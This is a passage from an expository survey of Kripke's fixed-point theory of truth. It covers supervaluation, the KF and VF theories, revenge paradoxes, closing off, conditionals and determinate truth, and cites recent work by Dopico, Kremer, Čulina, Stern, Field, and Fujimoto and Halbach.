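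Under this method, "λ is true or λ is not true" is true, because it is true under every completion. So is every other theorem of classical logic. The sentence "Every theorem of classical logic is true", which belongs to the language itself, is also true in the least fixed point. Under the strong Kleene rules, such theorems can lack a value, though they are true whenever they have one.

But neither "λ is true" nor "λ is not true" is true, because some completions put λ in the extension and others in the anti-extension. A disjunction can therefore be true when neither of its parts is. Similarly, "Something is P" can be true when no sentence of the form "a is P", where a names a particular thing, is true. *Supervaluations, truth, and intutionistic logic* (Dopico 2025) avoids this consequence by using models of intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics. In one version of the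 resulting theory, a true disjunction always has a true part, but excluded middle is no longer a law.

Kripke also considered admitting only some of the completions. We might require the extension to be consistent, so that it never contains both a sentence and its negation. Or we might require it to be maximal consistent, which means that it is consistent but adding any further sentence would make it inconsistent. Each restriction makes more laws true in the least fixed point:

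| Admissible completions | Every theorem of classical logic is true | No sentence is true together with its negation | For every sentence, it or its negation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | true | not true | not true |
| Consistent | true | true | not true |
| Maximal consistent | true | true | true |

Kripke warned that the last law needs care. It is true because every admissible completion obeys it, but the fixed point itself does not, since neither λ nor its negation is true in any fixed point. Similarly, the law that a true disjunction has a true part is true because every maximal consistent set obeys it, but "λ or not λ" is a counterexample because it is true and neither of its parts is. Supervaluation with maximal consistent completions thus preserves the usual laws of truth as sentences of the language, but the truth predicate's extension at a fixed point does not obey all of them.

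Supervaluation is also harder to capture in axioms than the strong Kleene rules. If we hold the natural numbers fixed, the interpretations of "true" that satisfy the axioms of the theory KF are exactly the strong Kleene fixed points. Dopico, Nicolai and Stern (2025) explain in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* why no theory can do the same for supervaluation. We can check whether a set of sentences satisfies a theory's axioms by considering only the numbers and that set, but to check whether it is a supervaluational fixed point, we must consider every set that completes it. The definition therefore has the Π¹₁ form, "for every set, …", and is too complex for such axioms to capture. As a result, the theory VF, which was meant to describe supervaluational truth, also allows interpretations of "true" that are not supervaluational fixed points.

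In 2018, Stern proposed a simpler substitute, in which a sentence is true if arithmetic can prove it from something that is true under the strong Kleene rules. Dopico and his co-authors, including Stern, found mistakes in the original paper, which had treated two different constructions as having the same fixed points. Both constructions keep the truths of classical logic and arithmetic, including "λ or not λ", and have suitable axioms, but they lose different things.

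In the first construction, just described, every sentence counted as true in a fixed point has a justification, because it follows from something that is true under the strong Kleene rules. But the construction relies on finite proofs. For some predicates P, there is a proof that 0 is P, another that 1 is P, and so on, but no single proof covers all the numbers. So each of these sentences is true, but "Every number is P" is not.

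The second construction keeps adding whatever follows from sentences already counted as true, including "Every number is P" once all its instances are counted as true. If we start with no sentences, it reaches the same least fixed point as supervaluation with all completions. But it never removes a sentence we start with. If we start with "τ₁ or τ₂", where τ₁ and τ₂ are two truth-tellers, that disjunction stays true, although neither part ever becomes true and the disjunction isn't a logical truth. Supervaluation with all completions would not count it as true, because one completion makes both truth-tellers false. Dopico and colleagues conclude that we have to choose between the two approaches.

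### A test with three sentences

The choice of rules and fixed point also affects sentences that seem to have perfectly definite truth values. Recall the three sentences of the tiny classical language that contains its own truth predicate:

- α: β is true or γ is true.
- β: α is true.
- γ: α is not true.

Either α is true or it isn't. If it is, β is true, and if it isn't, γ is true. Either way, β or γ is true, which is what α says. So α and β are true and γ is false. Gupta and his colleague Nuel Belnap, who developed the rival revision theory of truth, regard this reasoning as correct and count it in their theory's favor that the theory gives the same result.

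α, β and γ all lack truth values in the strong Kleene least fixed point, because α can get one only after β or γ does, and each of those can get one only after α does. The largest intrinsic fixed point does give them values. If we start with α and β in the extension and γ in the anti-extension, α and β come out true and γ comes out false, so the jump keeps these values.

If α were false, β and γ would both have to be false, but γ can be false only if α is true. So α is never false in any fixed point, and it follows that β is never false and γ is never true. As with δ, we can therefore take any fixed point, make α and β true and γ false, and continue the stages. These values are therefore intrinsic, so the largest intrinsic fixed point includes them and agrees with ordinary reasoning.

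Supervaluation with maximal consistent completions gives the same answer in its least fixed point. γ is the negation of β, so every maximal consistent set contains exactly one of them. α is therefore true at stage 0, when "true" is still undefined everywhere. At stage 1, α is in the extension of "true", which makes β true and γ false.

If we admit all completions, or all consistent ones, α has no value, because some completions put neither β nor γ in the extension. The sentence "α is true or not true" still holds under both schemes. The ordinary reasoning fails at the step from "α is not true" to "γ is true", because a completion can make the first true without the second.

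Philip Kremer (2009), in *Comparing Fixed-Point and Revision Theories of Truth*, uses a different test, based on a language with nothing paradoxical in it. The language can name its sentences only by quoting them, and its only predicates are "true" and identity. No sentence can name itself, because a sentence's quotation is longer than the sentence. We might expect every sentence to have a truth value. Under supervaluation they all do, even in the least fixed point, and under either set of Kleene rules they all do in the largest intrinsic fixed point. But in the least fixed point under the Kleene rules, "Everything is either true or not true" has no value, because it could become true only after every sentence, including itself, had a value.

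Kremer also proved that the least fixed point keeps all its true sentences as we move from the weak Kleene rules to the strong ones, then to supervaluation with all completions, with consistent completions, and finally with maximal consistent completions. The same does not hold for the largest intrinsic fixed points.

### Which fixed point is truth?

Kripke declined to recommend any particular set of rules or fixed point. He called the least fixed point probably the most natural model of the intuitive concept of truth, but was not sure that there was a fact about which choice fits natural language. One objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that his theory seems to violate the supervenience of semantics. We would expect the meanings of words other than "true", together with the facts, to determine which sentences are true. Yet even when all of these are fixed,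 the truth-teller is true in some acceptable interpretations, false in others and neither in others.

One response is that a particular fixed point, usually the least, gives the correct interpretation of "true". In 1988, Michael Kremer argued that this misunderstands the theory. On his reading, the concept of truth consists entirely of the rule Kripke gives his imaginary learner for asserting and denying sentences. Every fixed point satisfies this rule, so nothing in the concept of truth makes one of them the correct interpretation.

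Philip Kremer illustrates the disagreement with two communities that live in the same circumstances and use every word except "true" in the same way. The first uses "true" according to the least fixed point, and the second uses it according to another fixed point, which might, for instance, count the truth-teller as true. Someone who identifies truth with the least fixed point has to say that the second community doesn't mean truth by "true", even though A and "A is true" always have the same status in that community's language. On Michael Kremer's reading, both communities mean truth, but they speak different languages.

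The learner ends up at the least fixed point because the learner starts without calling any sentence true or false. The rule itself doesn't require that starting point, so the learner's story doesn't favor the least fixed point. Michael Kremer's reading therefore fits the rule better, but it gives up the supervenience of semantics. Kremer and Rivello (2023) report in *Notes to The Revision Theory of Truth* that Kripke endorsed this reading in correspondence.

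## What the language cannot say about itself

No choice of rules or fixed point lets speakers of Kripke's language state truly that the liar sentence λ is not true. Kripke thought that many supporters of truth-value gaps had hoped for a universal language, in which one can express everything that can be stated at all. Tarski's theorem didn't rule this out, because it covers only languages without gaps. But Kripke doubted that the goal was achievable, and wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." One reason was that he had constructed the least fixed point in a set-theoretic metalanguage, not in the language itself. The other was that we can state some facts about the language, such as the fact that λ is not true, only in the metalanguage.

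### The status of the liar

λ is the sentence "λ is not true", so anyone who tries to say in the language that λ is not true simply repeats λ. Since λ has no truth value in any fixed point, the remark has none either.

Saying that λ is neither true nor false doesn't help. Under the strong Kleene rules, we can replace "A is true" with A anywhere in a sentence without changing the sentence's status in a fixed point. If "A is false" means that the negation of A is true, the following holds for any sentence A:

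1. "A is neither true nor false" means "A is not true, and not-A is not true".
2. "A is not true" has the same status as not-A, and therefore as "not-A is true".
3. "Not-A is not true" has the same status as not-not-A, and therefore as "A is true".
4. So "A is neither true nor false" has the same status as "A is both true and false".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that supporters of gaps must be careful how they state their view. They can reject both descriptions of λ, as long as rejecting a claim doesn't commit them to its negation. Kripke could describe λ as lacking a value because his metalanguage has no gaps. In a given fixed point, a sentence either has a truth value or doesn't.

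We could try to express this missing notion with the stronger "not" considered earlier, which turns gaps into truths but stops the jump from being monotone. If we write it as ~, then ~A is false if A is true, and true in every other case. Now let μ (mu) be the sentence "~(μ is true)". In a fixed point, μ and "μ is true" would have the same status, but:

- If "μ is true" is true, μ is false.
- If "μ is true" is false, μ is true.
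- If "μ is true" has no value, μ is true.

A language that contains μ has no fixed point. This is a revenge paradox, a new paradox built from the notion used to describe the solution to the old one.

*On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein 2011) shows that a language can avoid this result if we restrict self-reference. Wintein's language has a predicate "ungrounded" that is true of exactly the sentences without a truth value, so "λ is ungrounded" is true. Speakers can still form liar sentences and Yablo's list using "true" and "false", but not self-referential sentences using "ungrounded". This excludes "This sentence is false or ungrounded", which would be true if and only if it were false or ungrounded. But Kripke defends self-reference by arguing that we may name a string of marks before interpreting it, and this argument also applies to strings containing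 "ungrounded".

### Ordinary speech and reflection

Kripke defended his theory by saying that it describes language at a stage before speakers reflect on how sentences come to be true. He argued that words like "grounded" and "paradoxical" can stay in the metalanguage because they enter natural language only when philosophers begin to think about its semantics. He said that the remark that the liar sentence is not true also belongs to this later stage.

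This is convincing for "grounded", but less convincing for "not true", which is an ordinary expression. The bystander in Gaifman's example can say without any philosophy that neither Nixon's sentence nor Dean's is true, yet that remark has no truth value in the least fixed point.

*Groundedness* (Kriener 2014) separates Kripke's two reasons for doubting that a universal language is possible. Even if we accept that the language can't describe the liar's status, we might worry that groundedness, as a notion of the metalanguage, doesn't help us understand truth in our own language. Kriener therefore adds tense operators to the language, so that speakers can say that if A is true, then A held earlier. This expresses the order in which Kripke's learner proceeds. If time is well-ordered, as the ordinals are, the models of Kriener's theory correspond exactly to the stages of Kripke's construction.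 But no proof system can derive everything that follows from that assumption, so Kriener's formal system assumes only that time is linear. This partly answers Kripke's first reason, the worry about groundedness, but doesn't address revenge.

Contextualists think the reflection Kripke set aside is central to the paradox. Charles Parsons and Michael Glanzberg consider the liar sentence "This sentence does not express a true proposition." If it expresses no proposition, then it doesn't express a true one. But that is what it says, so it seems to express a true proposition after all. Both steps look sound, and contextualists accept both. They hold that the context changes during the reasoning, so that the sentence expresses no proposition in the first context and a true one in the second.

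Kripke thought his approach confirmed much of Parsons's 1974 paper, and Kripke's later stage of language resembles a new context. But contextualists still disagree about what triggers the change of context and where in the reasoning it occurs. Burge's hidden subscripts are one attempt to explain the change.

Scott Soames and Vann McGee instead deny that the language lacks anything it needs. They hold that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact, which the word "true" doesn't have to express. One argument for this is that we use "true" to endorse everything someone said without repeating it, and this works as long as A and "A is true" always have the same status. But Kripke's solution depends on this further fact, and it is hard to explain the solution without calling the liar "not true". If "not true" has its ordinary meaning in that explanation, the language is missing part of our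 concept of truth.

### The closed-off model

Kripke also considered a different intuition, that if A lacks a truth value then A is not true, so "A is true" should be false. To accommodate it, he took a fixed point and made "true" false of everything outside its extension. He called this closing off the predicate. The result is a classical model, in which every sentence is true or false. Sentences that already had truth values keep them, and the others gain one. If we close off the strong Kleene least fixed point, we get the following:

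| Sentence | In the fixed point | In the closed-off model | Does "true" apply to it in the closed-off model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | true | true | yes |
| λ | no value | true | no |
| τ (the truth-teller) | no value | false | no |
| λ or not λ | no value | true | no |

Speakers can now truly say that λ is not true. The full T-schema can't hold, because the language is classical and contains λ, but a restricted version does:

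> If A is true or not-A is true, then A is true if and only if A.

"Snow is white" meets the condition. λ doesn't, because neither λ nor its negation is in the extension of "true".

Closing off the predicate removes the gaps, but the liar sentence λ is then true in the model even though "true" doesn't apply to it. The predicate still applies only to the sentences that were true in the original fixed point. Truth in the closed-off model is a different property, which we must define in a metalanguage, as Tarski did. Kripke thought it reasonable to regard this second property as the genuine concept of truth for the closed-off language.

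In *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth*, Čulina (2023) argues that closing off completes the solution, provided we start from the largest intrinsic fixed point. When we evaluate a sentence, he says, we look at the sentences it depends on and ask whether exactly one assignment of truth values is possible. Kripke's learner instead collects truths and waits for the sentence to appear among them, and would therefore wait forever for the liar without discovering that it has no value. Čulina adds that someone who teaches the learner to use "true" must already understand the word.

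He supports his choice with an example from Gupta. Two speakers, A and B, make these remarks about each other:

- A: Everything B says is true.
- A: Something B says is not true.
- B: At most one thing A says is true.

All of A's other statements are false, and all of B's other statements are true. A's two remarks contradict each other, so at most one is true. B's remark is therefore true, which makes A's first remark true and the second false. As with α, β and γ earlier, the largest intrinsic fixed point gives the three remarks the values we expect, while the strong Kleene least fixed point leaves all three without a truth value.

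Gupta then replaced A's remarks with a truth-teller and the claim that "the truth-teller is not true" is true. B's remark still seems true, since A's new remarks can't both be true, but it has no value in the largest intrinsic fixed point. Čulina replies that we are now thinking about the closed-off model, where B's remark is true. Yet we believe B for the same reason in both cases, so it seems arbitrary to say that our reasoning concerns the fixed point in one case and the closed-off model in the other.

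Čulina compares truth in the closed-off model to truth in any science. The closed-off language describes a fixed point much as the language of engineering describes engines, and we can discuss the truth of its sentences in a further language without raising a new problem about paradox. This comparison makes the metalanguage less mysterious, but English uses the word "true" at both levels, and Kripke aimed to explain how one predicate could work at both.

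### KF and its theorem about the liar

Solomon Feferman turned Kripke's construction into a theory in classical logic, now known as KF, for Kripke–Feferman. Its axioms follow the rules for building the extension of "true". Two of them are:

- "A is true" is true if and only if A is true.
- "A is not true" is true if and only if not-A is true.

KF has no axiom that not-A is true whenever A is not true, because neither the liar sentence λ nor its negation is in the truth predicate's extension in a strong Kleene fixed point with gaps.

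KF alone doesn't settle whether λ is true, but it does if we add a consistency axiom, which says that no sentence is true together with its negation. Suppose that λ is true. Since λ is "λ is not true", the second axiom above implies that not-λ is also true, which contradicts consistency. So λ is not true. This conclusion is λ itself, so the theory proves λ and also proves that λ is not true.

Reinhardt raised this difficulty in 1986, and Leon Horsten later took it as a sign that the theory is philosophically unsound. Čulina answers that the two results concern different interpretations. λ holds in the closed-off model, which KF's theorems describe, but it isn't true in the fixed point, which KF's truth predicate describes. This removes the apparent conflict, but it also means we can't use that predicate to endorse everything KF proves.

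In *Minimising disquotational truth*, Brocci and Leigh (2026) discuss a test that makes this a serious drawback. If we trust a theory of truth, we should be able to add to it the statement that everything it proves is true. KF with consistency fails because it proves both λ and that λ is not true. Without the consistency axiom, KF still proves "λ or not λ" by classical logic. If this disjunction is true, KF's axioms imply that λ or its negation is true, and that if either is true, so is the other. The truth predicate therefore applies to both.

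Brocci and Leigh start instead from a classical theory that accepts the T-schema only for sentences in which every "true" is inside an even number of negations, possibly none. This excludes λ, and the theory passes the test. But the theory holds in every fixed point of a suitable jump, not just the least one. They therefore extend it with proofs that can loop back on themselves, under conditions that keep the reasoning sound for the least fixed point. The extended theory is much stronger in arithmetic, but it still doesn't allow the T-schema to be applied to λ.

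### The missing conditional

Languages with truth-value gaps are also poor at expressing "if". Under the strong Kleene rules, even "if λ then λ" has no truth value, and neither does the T-schema for λ. Supervaluation makes "if λ then λ" true, but it makes the T-schema for λ false, because "λ is true if and only if λ is not true" is false under every completion. Feferman complained that in logics like strong Kleene "no sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". The problem extends to "All As are Bs", which we normally understand as a conditional about each thing.

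Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, uses Curry's paradox to explain why a better conditional can't obey all the usual rules. Let κ (kappa) be the sentence "If κ is true, then 1 = 0".

1. Suppose that κ is true.
2. Then κ holds, so if κ is true, 1 = 0.
3. From 1 and 2, 1 = 0.
4. We derived 1 = 0 from the supposition that κ is true, so if κ is true, then 1 = 0.
5. Line 4 is κ, so κ is true.
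6. From 4 and 5, 1 = 0.

This argument does not use negation. If we keep the usual structure of proofs, we must restrict either the inferences between κ and "κ is true" or the rule used at line 4, which lets us turn a derivation into a conditional.

Hartry Field restricted the rule we ordinarily use to prove conditionals. In 2008 he added a conditional to Kripke's framework that makes "if A then A" hold for every sentence A. His theory still lets us replace A with "A is true", so the whole T-schema follows. Stern keeps the rule. His conditional "if A then B" is true under an interpretation if every admissible extension of that interpretation that makes A true also makes B true. Some of these extensions aren't fixed points, so we can't always replace A with "A is true" inside a conditional, and the T-schema doesn't hold for every sentence. Field's theory is therefore closer than Stern's to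 Kripke's aim of a truth predicate that we can always remove.

Field also uses his conditional to define an operator, "determinately", which lets his language describe the liar as not determinately true. Kripke's language cannot do this. But Field's language also contains a sentence that says of itself that it is not determinately true. If this sentence is determinately true, then it is false, and if it isn't, then it is true, though not determinately so. Field avoids a contradiction by refusing to assume that the sentence either is or isn't determinately true. To describe its status, he uses a stronger operator, "determinately determinately". This operator leads to a new liar sentence, which requires a still stronger operator, and so on through infinitely many operators.

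No operator in this series can separate the sentences that are simply true from all the others. If one were true when applied to a true sentence and false otherwise, we could put "not" in front of it and recover the gap-closing negation ~. Field's sequence therefore lets us describe each of these liars in turn, but no single notion in it covers them all.

Theories that count the liar as both true and false have the opposite problem: they can easily express the liar's status, but critics argue that they can't express that an ordinary truth is only true. Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi proposed a general recipe for revenge paradoxes in 2020. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their conclusion that the main families of non-classical theories all fail to characterize either the paradoxical sentences or the unparadoxical ones. If they are right, adding more operators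 of the same kind won't solve the problem.

### Determinateness in classical logic

Other recent theories keep classical logic and treat truth and determinateness as separate notions. *Classical Determinate Truth I* (Fujimoto and Halbach, 2024) introduces the theory CD, which has a predicate for each. Its truth predicate follows the classical rules for all sentences, so not-A is true exactly when A is not, and there are no gaps. The T-schema holds only for determinate sentences. Since the T-schema for λ would lead to a contradiction, CD proves that λ is not determinate. In CD, unlike in KF alone, one can therefore state what is wrong with the liar.

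*On Classical Determinate Truth* (2024) connects this approach to Kripke's by defining determinateness instead of adding it as a basic notion. To obtain a model, we take a closed-off fixed point and put every sentence that is true in it into the extension of "true". The new predicate thus expresses truth in the closed-off model, which Kripke had to leave to the metalanguage. But changing the predicate can also change the truth values of sentences that contain it. λ was true in the closed-off model, so "true" now applies to it, and "λ is not true" becomes false. In the new model, "true" again fails to match truth for the whole language.

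William Reinhardt and, more recently, Andrew Bacon identified a limit on all classical theories of this kind. Suppose a theory includes the T-schema for every determinate sentence, and let C be the sentence "C is not both determinate and true". If C were determinate, the T-schema would apply, so C would be true if and only if C. But if C is determinate, then C holds if and only if C is not true. This is a contradiction, so C is not determinate. Therefore C is not both determinate and true, which is C itself. The theory thus proves both C and that C is not determinate, much as KF with consistency proves both λ and that λ is not true. Anyone who accepts such a theory must accept some of its theorems without being able to call them determinate, since adding the rule that whatever the theory proves is determinate would make it inconsistent.
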